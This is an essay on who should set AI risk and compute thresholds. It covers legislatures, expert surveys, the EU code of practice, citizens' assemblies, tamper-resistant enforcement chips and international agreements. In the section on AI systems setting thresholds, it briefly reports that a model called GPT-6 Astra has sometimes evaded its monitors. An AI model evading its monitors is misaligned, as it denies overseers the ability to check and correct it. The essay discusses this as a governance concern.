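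A legislature can prepare for some emergencies by allowing an agency to halt a dangerous training run for a few weeks on expert advice. The agency would then have to justify the halt or let it lapse. This lets experts act quickly while leaving the lasting decision about acceptable risk to people voters can remove.

An AI disaster could kill people in countries that had no vote on the compute threshold. A national legislature has a better claim than a company to decide for its own citizens, but it has no such claim to decide for foreigners, and better procedures would not give it one.

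### Options, limits and mixed panels

If experts can't avoid value choices and representatives can't judge the evidence alone, the two groups must work together. There are three main proposals for how they could do this.

#### Experts set out the options

In *Science and Decisions*, the National Research Council recommended that assessors estimate risk to help officials choose between courses of action, rather than as an end in itself. Officials, scientists and affected groups should first agree on the possible options. Assessors then work out how each would change the risk, and officials choose. Public involvement has time limits so that a decision gets made, and officials' preferences must not influence the estimates.

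For an AI threshold, the legislature would get something like the table above. It could compare the consequences without agreeing on a general theory of acceptable risk. But whoever draws up the list of options has considerable power. Suppose the experts add a middle threshold that covers 20 models, costs $100 million and leaves a 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster, or two expected deaths a year. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one averts three deaths at about $17 million each. Moving from the middle to the low one averts one more, for $100 million. The legislature that gives extra weight to disasters will pay up to $60 million per death averted, so it now chooses the middle threshold. With only the high and low thresholds to choose from, it would have chosen the low one, although its values were the same. So it matters that representatives help draw up the list and can ask for options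 the experts left out.

#### Representatives set a limit and experts translate it

A legislature could instead state the risk it will accept, such as a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 that AI causes a disaster with 10,000 deaths. Experts would then look for the cheapest threshold that meets this limit, which is the middle one in the example. If better algorithms later made smaller models more dangerous, the experts could lower the compute threshold to keep the risk within the legislature's limit, without asking for a new law. The FRONTIER Act would not allow them to do this.

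A risk limit is hard to translate into a threshold. If experts' estimates of the risk at the middle threshold range from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50,000, the risk could be well above or well below the limit, and whoever picks the estimate makes the real decision. A legislature that sets a limit therefore also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, which would mean aiming for a lower risk than the limit in case the estimate is wrong.

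A fixed limit can also ignore the benefits of what it prohibits. The Delaney clause in American food law is an extreme case because it bans any food additive that causes cancer, however small the risk. Scientists only have to establish that the hazard exists, which leaves little doubt that Congress made the value judgement. But a similar rule for AI could ban a model with enormous benefits because of a tiny danger.

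#### A mixed panel decides both

Experts, companies, officials and members of the public could sit on one panel and settle the estimate and the limit together. Raman and colleagues want several kinds of stakeholder to deliberate about thresholds, and their own work benefited from a range of views. Their first draft dealt with malicious uses of advanced AI. After consulting people from universities, companies, civil society and government, they widened its scope to include harms such as large-scale discrimination. Experts asked only for the probability of an attack might never have raised these harms. However, the researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, so the experience supports broad consultation more than it supports a panel with the power to decide.

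A panel that decides both questions can hide the reasons for its decision. One member may vote for the high threshold because she thinks a disaster very unlikely, and another because he would rather spend the money on hospitals. The public record would show two identical votes, but if new tests show that the models are more dangerous, she should change her vote and he may have no reason to. Voters also can't remove panel members they dislike.

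The second proposal is the best basis for a compute threshold, because the number will need frequent revision and the limit that legislators set will not. It would work better with parts of the other two. Legislators should see the costs of several options before they choose the limit, and a mixed panel could advise them on which harms to include.

### Could an AI system set the threshold?

In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), Oxford legal researcher Caputo suggests that AI systems could do some of the experts' work. He compares them to government agencies, which also know more about their subject than the legislators and judges who supervise them. Judges often can't tell whether an agency reached the right answer, but they can check whether it followed the legislature's instructions, considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons.

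Caputo would apply similar safeguards to an AI system that proposes the threshold at which developers must test their models thoroughly. People would give the system a clear principle to follow. It would have to explain its proposal and respond to public comments, and an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the result. He adds that society might want people to design the most critical risk thresholds themselves, or at least supervise the work closely.

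He hopes researchers will be able to examine an AI system's reasoning more fully than anyone can examine an official's. The evidence so far is mixed, since GPT-6 Astra has sometimes evaded its monitors. There is also a conflict of interest if the system comes from a company the threshold will bind. Having an official make the final decision offers little protection if that official has no other source of facts and approves whatever the system proposes.

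These problems are smaller where people can check the work. For example, an AI system could regularly re-estimate how much compute developers need to reach a given test score, and human experts could repeat a sample of the calculations. The experts could not check in the same way whether a legislature should count a death in a disaster once or five times.

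## What experts and the public say when they are asked

If choosing an acceptable level of risk is a value judgement, experts have no special right to make it. Surveys can show whether they want to make it and who else they would trust to do so. In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues ran the first survey devoted to thresholds for advanced AI, which they published in August 2025. They invited 379 people, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to a network of experts that advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the rest were AI researchers from outside that network. About a quarter of the participants worked in universities, a quarter in the public sector, and slightly over a fifth each in companies and civil society.

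Participants scored 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any of them. Between 126 and 128 people responded to each of the five statements about who should set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
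| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |

The experts clearly rejected leaving thresholds to companies. The average score was −1.43, and no other statement in the survey scored lower. Since the lowest possible answer was −2, at least 71% of the experts must have disagreed. The evidence that they rejected leaving thresholds to governments alone is much weaker, because the average of −0.42 could occur even if almost half of them mildly agreed.

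The fourth option is the closest to existing law. Its example, in which governments set outer bounds and companies set individual thresholds, is roughly California's approach. An average near zero could mean that most respondents had no strong view or that supporters and opponents cancelled out. Either way, the experts as a group did not endorse the arrangement that most legislators have chosen.

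The experts did endorse panels, but the statement they scored described panels in a way that was easy to support. It listed governments, companies, universities, civil society and affected people as possible members, so almost every participant could imagine someone like themselves on one. It didn't specify who would appoint the members or what would happen if they disagreed. Participants who pictured a panel advising a legislature could have given the same score as those who pictured a panel making the final decision. Participants also scored each option separately instead of choosing between them, and a legislature advised by a panel was not among the options. The result is good evidence that experts want several groups involved, but only weak evidence that they want to take the decision away from elected bodies.

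### Setting, checking and enforcing

The experts were much more willing to let companies measure their own models than set the thresholds. The statement that companies should assess whether their own systems exceed a threshold scored 0.79, compared with 0.89 for assessment by state bodies and 1.28 for assessment by accredited third parties. The experts also wanted government authorities to be able to enforce thresholds (1.46), although they did not want governments alone to set them.

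Their distrust of companies seems to come largely from worries about conflicts of interest. The statement that such conflicts can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54, second in the survey only to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has exceeded a threshold, which scored 1.56. It is hard to disagree that conflicts of interest *can* have an influence, so the 1.54 probably overstates how common the experts think the problem is. But the statement that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold scored 1.44.

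The researchers asked separately who should give input to whoever sets the thresholds. Universities and research institutes scored highest, at 1.43, followed by civil society organisations (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected by the risks (1.04). The general public came last, at 0.66. Many participants worked for the kinds of institution that scored well, which may have raised those scores.

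Some participants were cautious about involving the public because, they said, most people lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a good reason not to ask the public how much compute makes a model dangerous, but a weaker reason not to ask how much danger to accept. Yet the experts favoured their own judgement on that question too. The statement that risk thresholds should reflect what a diverse set of experts considers acceptable scored 0.63. Chauncey Starr's method of basing thresholds on the risks people already take in everyday life scored −0.02, though the participants may have doubted the method rather than the public's judgement. The researchers did not offer them the option of asking the public directly what risk it would accept, or of leaving the limit to a legislature.

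### Companies and everyone else on compute

The experts disagreed most about the statement that some thresholds should be based on training compute, and on average they barely supported it (0.28). They were more willing to use compute to identify models for closer examination, though the private sector differed sharply from everyone else on this. Private-sector participants were close to neutral, with an average of −0.167, compared with 0.788 for the others.

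The private-sector group was small, probably about 25 people. If five of them had moved from mild disagreement to mild agreement, their average would have risen by 0.4 and become positive. But the gap fits a pattern in other answers:

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should identify models that need further scrutiny | −0.167 | 0.788 |
| Models with openly available parameters should have separate thresholds | −0.417 | 0.515 |
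| Companies should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.5 | 1.333 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and check | 0.667 | 1.455 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | −0.083 | 0.697 |

Respondents who work at companies were less keen on measuring compute, which outsiders can check, and less worried about the weaknesses of capability tests, which companies mostly run themselves. They may know from experience that compute is a poor guide and that the tests are better than outsiders think. They may also prefer a measure that their employers control. The survey can't separate these explanations, and both could be true.

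Schuett and colleagues did not list the question of who should set thresholds among those on which the sectors clearly differed. Given how large the listed gaps are, people in companies probably also disliked the idea of companies setting thresholds alone. That would be consistent with some developers' calls for outside rules, and would make it harder to dismiss the survey's firmest result as the view of people who don't build AI.

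The survey has other weaknesses. The researchers never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that this omission may have implied that thresholds are. Four participants objected that the fixed answers left no room for people who rejected the statements' assumptions. Only 116 people completed the survey. The answers also predate most of the events that might have changed experts' minds, including the frontier laws in California and New York and Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause.

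### A public consultation without much of the public

Alongside the survey, the OECD invited anyone to answer six open questions on its website between 26 July and 1 October 2024. People had to log in to comment. The organisers advertised the consultation through a blog post, emails and LinkedIn, but only 45 people took part.

Many of the consultation's participants were specialists, including Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the case for compute as an initial filter; Sara Hooker, who wrote the best-known case against compute thresholds; and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. At least three participants had also taken the expert survey. Heim's and Hooker's own papers were among the works participants recommended most often. The consultation was open to anyone, but people who had never heard of a compute threshold had little reason to visit the page.

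The study's results are better evidence of how specialists reason than of what the public thinks. Of the 45 participants, 26 wanted compute thresholds only in combination with other kinds of threshold, three thought compute thresholds were enough alone, and four strongly opposed them. Twenty-five called compute an imperfect proxy for risk. When participants discussed how to set thresholds, 12 stressed expert assessment and eight stressed consulting the public.

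### What 51–78% of experts agreed with

The survey in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked experts a different question from the one Raman and colleagues attribute to it. They cite its figure of 51–78% as the share of experts who agreed on the need for third parties to set thresholds for intolerable risk.

Experts in one survey judged whether each of 27 safety measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Under one measure, a third party, such as a regulator or standards organisation, would set red lines. Companies would monitor their models against these and prepare to halt development and deployment immediately if a model crossed one. Between 51% and 78% of the experts agreed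 that this measure would be effective, depending on the risk.

Nobody asked these experts to compare red lines set by a third party with red lines set by companies, so someone who thought any red line would help, whoever drew it, could have agreed. Participants were also told to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Those assumptions remove most of the reasons for preferring one rule-setter to another. Uuk and colleagues warn that agreeing a measure would work is not the same as supporting it.

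Raman and colleagues also repeat the figure that almost 97% of experts considered such a halt technically feasible. About 3% had ticked "not feasible", an option meant for measures that science does not yet understand well enough to implement robustly, so the other 97% had not necessarily judged that a company would or could stop. In their comments, several experts doubted that companies would halt while competing with one another.

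The comments bear more directly on who should decide. Several experts stressed the importance of outside evaluation and of red lines defined in law. Others found it hard to see how anyone could define a red line for bias or for damage to democracy. Only 76 of the 303 experts invited completed the survey, and about six of those 76 worked in industry. Three of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. The survey supports the claim that many experts expect enforced red lines to reduce risk, but it can't be used to estimate what share of experts want third parties to draw them.

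### Consulted on the EU's code of practice

Surveys record opinions that nobody has to act on. A consultation goes further because the people who will write the rule ask for views on it. They can still reject every comment, whereas they would have to count a vote even if they disagreed with it. The drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI involved a large consultation that gave its participants no vote.

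The AI Act required the Commission's AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. In July 2024 the office invited interested organisations and experts to take part, and eligible applicants had to sign up by 25 August, according to the European Commission. Almost 1,000 participants joined the first online meeting on 30 September, including AI developers, companies that build on developers' models, copyright holders, civil society groups and academics. The participants had volunteered, so they were not a representative sample of Europeans, and organisations with staff to spare for a long technical process could join more easily.

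The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that the AI Office appointed independent experts to write the text, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The office considered their expertise, experience and independence, as well as the balance of countries and genders. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a cycle in which the chairs published a draft, met the working groups, took written comments for two weeks and revised the text. They planned three such rounds.

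With so many participants, few could speak. If 1,000 people had split evenly among the four groups and each had spoken for two minutes, each group's meeting would have lasted more than eight hours. For the first draft, the organisers planned to invite a balanced set of participants to speak and let the rest give their views through interactive tools, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

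The chairs held separate workshops with AI developers in each round because the code would apply mainly to them. The workshops made sense because developers can explain whether a proposed test is practical. But they also gave developers, who had a direct interest in weaker duties, more time with the drafters than most participants had. The AI Office promised to make the discussions transparent, which would let others see what developers had asked for. Representatives of the member states had their own channel through the AI Board, which coordinates how national governments apply the Act. By March 2025 the chairs also planned to invite civil society organisations, according to the Commission.

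The participants influenced the code, which requires companies that sign it to define tiers of risk for their models. But participants could not approve or reject the code, or change the Act's compute threshold. The chairs decided which comments to adopt, the AI Office and the AI Board assessed the result, and the Commission had the power to approve it.

IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reported that industry groups largely found the drafts too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the 13 drafters had deferred too much to technology companies. Complaints from both sides don't show that the drafters found a fair balance, because both groups would have had reason to complain about almost any text. A better test would be to compare successive drafts with the comments on them and count whose changes the chairs accepted.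 This would be easier if drafters had to publish their reasons for rejecting major comments, as American agencies must.

### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 American adults to help draft and vote on a new set of principles for an AI model. Anthropic trains its models partly with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles, the "constitution", guides how a model should behave. Anthropic's staff had written the existing list.

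According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the organisers looked for a group that roughly matched the country's adults by age, gender, income and region. The group was therefore much more representative than the EU's 1,000 volunteers. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. The software looks for patterns in the votes, including statements that have support from people who otherwise disagree.

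The organisers turned the results into a constitution and trained a new model to follow it. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the participants agreed with the company's own constitution on some points and had different preferences on others. Their votes therefore changed the rules for at least one model. No participant in the EU process affected its text so directly.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argued that the public should have a say in how AI behaves because AI will shape how people work and communicate on a huge scale. It also described written principles as easier for the public to understand and oversee than other ways of training a model. This is an advantage because people with no technical training can judge whether a chatbot should take sides in an argument, just as they can judge a rule for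 a newspaper or a school.

But the participants had only as much power as Anthropic gave them. The company and its partner chose the question, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", and decided how to combine the votes into one document. The exercise did not oblige Anthropic to use the public's constitution for the models it sells. The participants voted only on how a chatbot should behave, not on how dangerous a model Anthropic may build or what safeguards it needs. In 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause, and it did not need their consent to do so.

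The same method would probably work less well for questions about acceptable risk. People can react to a sentence about a chatbot's manners in a few seconds, but to choose a limit on risk they would need time to study the tradeoffs, question experts and hear one another's reasons. A platform built around quick votes doesn't provide that.

### Citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly is meant to provide that time. The organisers choose members by lot, usually adjusting the selection so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question over several days and vote on recommendations. Because the organisers invite them, an assembly can include people who would never join an online consultation about AI. In 2024 the Belgian government brought together an assembly of 60 people to discuss AI over three weekends. They could vote on recommendations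 but had no power over EU policy.

Assemblies can still have a large effect if a government commits to taking them seriously. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended allowing abortion, which the constitution then almost entirely banned. A parliamentary committee examined the proposal, the government called a referendum, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters chose to remove the ban. The assembly's role was to give politicians a considered judgement from people who were not running for office.

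A referendum on a compute threshold would make little sense because the number would soon be out of date. An assembly could instead recommend a limit on risk, which experts would translate into a threshold. The members would depend on whoever selected the expert speakers and prepared the cost estimates, so an organiser with a stake in the outcome could steer them. Letting opposing groups of experts choose some of the speakers and letting members call others would help.

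Even a well-run assembly of 100 people has no authority to bind millions who did not elect it. But a legislature could give the members more than a chance to comment by promising in advance to hold a recorded vote on the limit they propose. Legislators could still reject the limit, but they would have to do so in public and answer for it at the next election.

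## Should tool builders be kept out of rule-making?

A legislature could take an assembly's advice on risk, have experts turn the limit into a compute threshold, and still not know whether developers obey it. For that it needs an enforcement tool, such as a program that logs computation or a chip that can stop a training run. The firms, laboratories and public projects that could build one know a great deal about AI hardware, and many have opinions about the rules too. The argument for keeping them out of rule-making has four premises:

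1. Tool builders have commercial or political interests in what the tool enforces.
2. Skill in making a tool gives nobody authority over how much risk is acceptable.
3. A general tool can serve many rules, so its builders don't have to choose one.
4. Parties who distrust one another will accept a tool only if its maker cannot choose the rule.

The conclusion is that different people should make the rules and build the tools. This could mean strict separation, in which builders have no part in making the rules, or separation of authority, in which builders advise openly but have no vote and cannot change a rule afterwards.

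If each tool could enforce only one rule, whoever designed the tool would also choose the rule. The argument therefore depends on tools being able to enforce different rules, an idea with a long history in computer science.

### Policy and mechanism in operating systems

An operating system divides a computer's processor and memory among other programs. *Mechanisms and Policies*, a set of teaching notes, gives the example of a timer that stops any one program from monopolizing the processor. The timer is a mechanism, and how long to set it for a particular user is a policy that people can change without altering the timer itself.

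Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University made this separation a basic principle of Hydra, an operating system they built in the 1970s. Levin and colleagues wrote in 1975 that Hydra's kernel, the privileged core of the system, consisted almost entirely of mechanisms. In a companion paper on security, Cohen explained that there were far too many protection problems for the designers to supply a policy for each.

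Wulf (1981), in *HYDRA/C.mmp*, the designers' own book about the system, describes how Hydra decided which job to run:

1. An ordinary program called a Policy Module gave each job a priority and a time slice, the longest it could run before another job got a turn.
2. The kernel ran the job with the highest priority. Jobs with equal priority took turns.
3. At intervals chosen by the Policy Module, the kernel handed the job back to it.
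4. The Policy Module could then change the job's priority or time slice, or clear it from memory to make room for others.

Several Policy Modules could run at once, so users with different needs could have different policies. But switching from the kernel to a Policy Module was too slow for decisions the system had to make constantly, so the designers built the basic rule, highest priority first, into the kernel and let users adjust the numbers. They called this a "parametrized" policy.

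A chip with an adjustable compute limit would work the same way. A legislature could raise the limit from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, but the chip's designers would already have decided that the rule would limit compute.

Wulf and his colleagues still liked the principle at the end of the project, but admitted they had not found an efficient way to carry it out. To fix this, some wanted to give the kernel more discretion and make Policy Modules more advisory, while others wanted to give Policy Modules more control. Slow communication would matter less for AI rules, because legislators change compute thresholds over months or years, but legislators would still have to decide how much to leave to the tool. Programmers haven't given up on the principle. *Policy/mechanism separation in the Warehouse-Scale OS* (2023) proposes moving policy decisions off the individual servers in very large data centres.

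Hydra's design principle separates the parts of a system and has no bearing on who should write each part. The same programmer could write both the kernel and a Policy Module. Anyone who wants different people to make the rules and the tools needs a further argument about interests, authority or trust.

In *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy* (2020), the computer scientist Bryan Ford applied the principle to government and made an argument about authority. He argued that an AI system may detect whether a car stopped at a junction, but people must decide whether the driver deserves suspicion. Drawing on the political philosopher Robert Dahl, he argued that only the governed are in a position to know their own interests, and that any guardian who decides for them, however wise or well-meaning, will eventually drift away from those interests.

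Ford was criticizing AI systems that make policy, not engineers who build tools. His point about guardians applies to both, since a chip designer who chose a country's compute threshold would be deciding for people who had never given the designer that power. His objection that machine-learning systems are opaque and repeat the biases of their training data applies less well to engineers, who can explain a recommendation and answer questions about it. Ford also concedes that no technology is fully neutral, which is a problem for the premise that builders don't have to choose a rule.

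### Interests and authority

A tool builder could gain from a rule. A company whose chips already counted operations would benefit from a law requiring all chips to do so. The same company might want a high compute threshold, because developers who can train larger models buy more chips. Its interests could therefore make it too strict on some rules and too lenient on others.

Builders can have political interests too, since people who spend years on an enforcement tool usually believe in enforcement. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (2025), Ammann and Dalrymple proposed adding a tamper-proof processor to AI chips to check claims about how people used the chips. They expected companies to develop the processor too slowly, if at all, and recommended a three-year, publicly backed programme costing about $30 million. Public money would reduce the commercial interest,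 but the people running the programme would still want governments to use what they had built.

Tool builders do have a stake in the rules, but so does almost everyone who knows enough to help, including AI developers, cloud companies and safety campaigners. A legislature that excluded them all would have few informed people left to ask. The experts surveyed in 2024 wanted AI companies to give input on thresholds but not to set them alone.

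Excluding interested builders from rule-making also doesn't make the tool itself trustworthy. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, recall how Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed the car's performance until the test was over. Volkswagen could have done this even if it had never discussed emissions limits with a regulator. Letting outsiders inspect the tool is better protection. Ammann and Dalrymple want engineers to design their chip in the open so that independent researchers can look for hidden weaknesses.

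The premise about authority is harder to dispute, for the same reasons that experts in general have no special right to decide what risk the public should bear. But it reaches further into the tool than its supporters might expect. Ammann and Dalrymple's chip would disable itself if it detected interference. Suppose a country has 100,000 of these chips, each worth $30,000, and the designers can choose between two settings. The sensitive setting catches 99% of attempts at tampering, but each year it wrongly disables one honest chip in 1,000:

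100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100 chips, or $3 million a year.

The other setting wrongly disables only one chip a year but misses a fifth of the attempts. An engineer can measure these error rates, but choosing a setting is a judgement about acceptable risk. It means deciding how many wrongly disabled chips honest users should have to accept to make cheating harder. If builders have no authority over such judgements, rule-setters must take part in designing the tool.

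### Code as regulation

Legal scholars noticed in the 1990s that engineers were making rules for the internet. Reidenberg (1998) argued in *Lex Informatica* that technical capabilities and design choices impose rules on network users, and that policymakers should recognise and use these rules. Kaminski (2023) restates his lesson, calling technology a regulatory force that people outside the legal system create.

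Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, made the idea famous. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000), he pointed out that the internet's basic protocols moved data without identifying the sender or the content. A government could ban certain material but would struggle to find out who had sent it. The engineers' design, which no legislature had voted for, made some laws hard to enforce. This protected free speech and also protected people who distributed child pornography.

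Lessig also gave an example of two designs that would lead to different rules. A website for adults might check a digital certificate that proved only the visitor's age, or one that also revealed the visitor's name, address and citizenship, as a driving licence does. A legislature could require age checks without loss of privacy under the first design, but under the second it would have to choose between them.

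Lessig concluded that people will decide how code regulates in any case, and that the public must choose whether to take part. This supports the premise that programmers have no special authority over values, but it counts against strictly separating rule-setters from builders. He wanted public values to shape the design, which can't happen if the two groups work apart.

### A chip that can only count

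Suppose a legislature wants to require a licence for training models that specialise in cyberattacks. Every large data centre already has chips that can count operations and stop at a limit unless the developer has a licence. The chips cannot detect what a model is for. Four developers are planning training runs:

| Model | Operations | Should need a licence? | Stopped at 10²⁶? | Stopped at 2 × 10²⁵? |
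|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | 2 × 10²⁶ | No | Yes | Yes |
| General assistant | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | 3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | Yes |
| Translation | 10²⁵ | No | No | No |

With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the chips stop two models that the legislature didn't mean to cover and miss the cyberattack model, which it did mean to cover. With a limit of 2 × 10²⁵, they stop all three. No other limit would work better, because any limit low enough to stop the cyberattack model also stops every model trained with more compute.

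The chips would help even less with a rule about how people use a finished model. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software might do almost the same calculations for the hospital's security team as for a criminal. To tell the two apart, somebody would have to check who the customers were or what they asked the model to do.

The legislature could still pass either law. But the chips would make a compute limit cheap to enforce, while a limit on purpose or use would need a new system and people to run it. Legislators with a small budget might settle for the compute limit and tell voters they had dealt with cyberattacks. The chips' designers would have influenced that choice without taking part in the debate.

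Compute limits have better justifications than convenience, such as Heim and Koessler's argument for using compute as a first filter. But even as a filter, a limit of 10²⁶ would miss the cyberattack model.

A more general chip would leave legislators more choice. Ammann and Dalrymple want theirs to support many kinds of rule and to accept updates as policy changes. It could confirm, for example, that a model had passed a safety test, without revealing anything else about the model. They consider it more ambitious to prove that a developer had not trained a model on certain data, such as material on biological weapons. Software updates can't add a connection that the hardware lacks, so legislators who might one day want rules about training data would have to ask for the necessary hardware before the chips were made.

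### Rules that the tool cannot check

Rule-setters who don't understand a tool can also write rules that it cannot enforce. Suppose a law limits each training run to 10²⁶ operations, and officials plan to enforce it with chips that each count only their own work. They expect a run to use 20,000 chips, so they set each chip's limit at

10²⁶ ÷ 20,000 = 5 × 10²¹ operations.

A developer could then use 40,000 chips and train with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the legal amount, without any chip exceeding its limit. Enforcing the law would require the chips to detect that they were working on the same run and add up their counts. An engineer who had worked on the chip could have pointed this out before the law passed.

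A rule can also cover work done long before the current run. If a developer starts from the parameters of an earlier model, the European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to train that model as well as the compute used in the new training. A meter that starts at zero for each job would miss the earlier training.

Exceptions raise a similar problem. *Lex Machina* (Gavaghan, 2017) cites a warning from a spokesperson for a British motoring organisation that a device preventing cars from speeding could stop a driver from accelerating out of danger. A driver who breaks a speed limit for a good reason can explain this to a court afterwards, but a device makes an exception only if its designers included one. If a legislature wants to exempt defensive security research from a compute limit, the builders need to know early enough to build in a way to grant the exemption.

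### When a tool invites rules

A tool that can enforce many different rules can also enforce bad ones. In the 1990s the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, created PICS, a system for labelling web pages. Filtering software could read the labels and block pages that a parent didn't want a child to see. W3C said PICS was value-neutral because it did not endorse any particular set of labels.

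Critics replied that this neutrality was limited. Lessig told ILPN in a 1997 interview that PICS would work for any type of content and that a filter could go anywhere between the publisher and the reader. A parent could install one, but so could an internet provider or a government. Computerworld reported campaigners' warnings that repressive governments would find the system's filtering rules easy to use. Roger Clarke complained that W3C had ignored his requests to distance itself from censorship, according to a message in W3C's *PICS Debate, September 1998*. Although W3C did not choose between labels, it made censorship easier by building the system.

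PICS also shows how builders can inform rule-making without having a vote. Paul Resnick, who worked on the system, answered questions about its effects on free speech in *PICS, Censorship, & Intellectual Freedom FAQ* (Resnick, 1999). He and Lawrence Lessig, one of the system's critics, also wrote a paper on how the internet's design made it difficult for governments to control access to speech, and how governments might respond. Legislators could learn from both works.

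Gavaghan thinks technology that makes a rule impossible to break can be "irresistible to regulators". His main example is a device that tests a driver's breath and prevents the car from starting if the driver has been drinking. From 2012, New Zealand's courts could order serious or repeat offenders to install one, and a 2017 law made the order mandatory for certain offences. He predicted that speeding drivers could be next. New Zealand would have wanted to stop drunk driving without the device, but the device made a stricter rule practical, and the same could happen with AI chips.

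A government might, for instance, pay for chips that report training compute and find that the chips can also reveal their location and stop a training run. Ammann and Dalrymple list both functions as possible uses. Once the chips were in place, officials could start using these functions at little extra cost. A legislature that opposed the functions would do better to exclude them from the design than to promise not to use them, since a later government could break the promise. The builders' advice would be especially useful here, because they would know which functions the tool needs and which could be left out.

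### Trust between rivals

Suppose two rival countries agree on a compute limit, and a company in one of them makes the chips that enforce it. If the company could change the limit by itself, the other country would have good reason to refuse the chips. Some proposed chips would therefore accept a new rule only if several parties had signed it.

Separation can create trust between people with much less at stake. *Governance Seams* (Frischmann and Ohm, 2023) gives the example of a university that marks exams anonymously. The registrar gives each student a number, proctors collect the papers, and the professor marks them without knowing whose they are. Frischmann and Ohm consider the extra work worthwhile because it keeps the marking fair.

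Students can trust anonymous grading even if the professor helped write the exam rules, because the professor still can't see the names. Similarly, the two countries need to be sure that the chipmaker cannot choose or alter the compute limit. Forbidding its engineers to discuss the limit would add little and could do harm, since a suspicious country would want to question them closely about possible back doors. That country might also suspect that their advice favoured its rival, but it could send its own engineers to check.

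### Advice without a vote

Under strict separation, builders would still influence the rules, because they would decide what the tool could measure and which functions it had. They would only be excluded from the discussions where others could question those decisions. Rule-setters would also be more likely to write rules that the tool couldn't check, or to overlook ways a later government could misuse it. The premise about trust doesn't require strict separation either.

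These objections defeat strict separation but not separation of authority, because builders can inform rule-makers without having a vote. An engineer can tell a legislature that the chips cannot add up their counts, and the legislature can use that information while deciding for itself how much risk the public should accept.

The EU's scientific panel can only advise, whereas the AI industry's seats on the board proposed in California's SB 1047 would have carried real authority. A chipmaker in one of those seats could have voted on rules that its own products might enforce.

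Advisers can end up making the decision when nobody else understands the subject. Ford argues that even when an AI system only recommends a policy, the person with the final say is tempted to accept whatever it suggests, so he would ban such recommendations altogether. An official who relied on a single chip designer could fall into the same habit. But banning builders' advice would leave the official knowing even less, and there are other ways to reduce the danger.

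A regulator can get advice from people who don't share the builder's interests. Gasser and colleagues recommend several evaluators with different incentives, and they want social scientists and affected communities involved as well as engineers. A regulator could pay a second team of engineers to examine the design and look for options the builder hadn't mentioned. It could also decide what the tool must measure before asking anyone to build it. Otherwise the builder can choose a design that supports only one rule and then truthfully advise that no other rule is practical.

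Builders should also advise in public and disclose what they stand to gain. In *The Code Is the Law*, Lessig (1999) judges code that regulates people partly by whether it does so openly. He thought that even companies that kept their programs secret could publish the rules those programs imposed. A chipmaker could likewise publish what its chip counts, what it misses and how often it makes mistakes, without revealing the whole design.

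Tool builders who are kept out of rule-making can still refuse to build a tool. An engineer might decline the work because they think a compute limit is too strict, or because they fear that a government would use location checks to track its opponents. Refusing is different from voting on the rule, because the government can hire someone else or enforce the rule through inspections and company records. But if only one company could make the chip needed for enforcement, its refusal could amount to a veto. If it offered to build the chip only in return for a higher threshold, it would be bargaining for the say in rule-making that it was meant to be denied. A government could weaken that bargaining position by funding a second supplier in advance.

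## Rules agreed between states and enforced on chips

Even with a sensible compute threshold and a reliable tool to enforce it, a country can be in danger from a model trained abroad. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects three reasons for agreeing on limits internationally. Harm from AI crosses borders. Competing states may neglect safety for fear of falling behind. Checking compliance will probably take cooperation, because the supply chain for AI chips runs through many countries.

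A country that paused alone would gain little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The estimates are rough and come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who want to postpone superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task), perhaps for decades. But a government that wanted a much milder limit would have the same problem with its rivals.

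### Who would set and revise the limit

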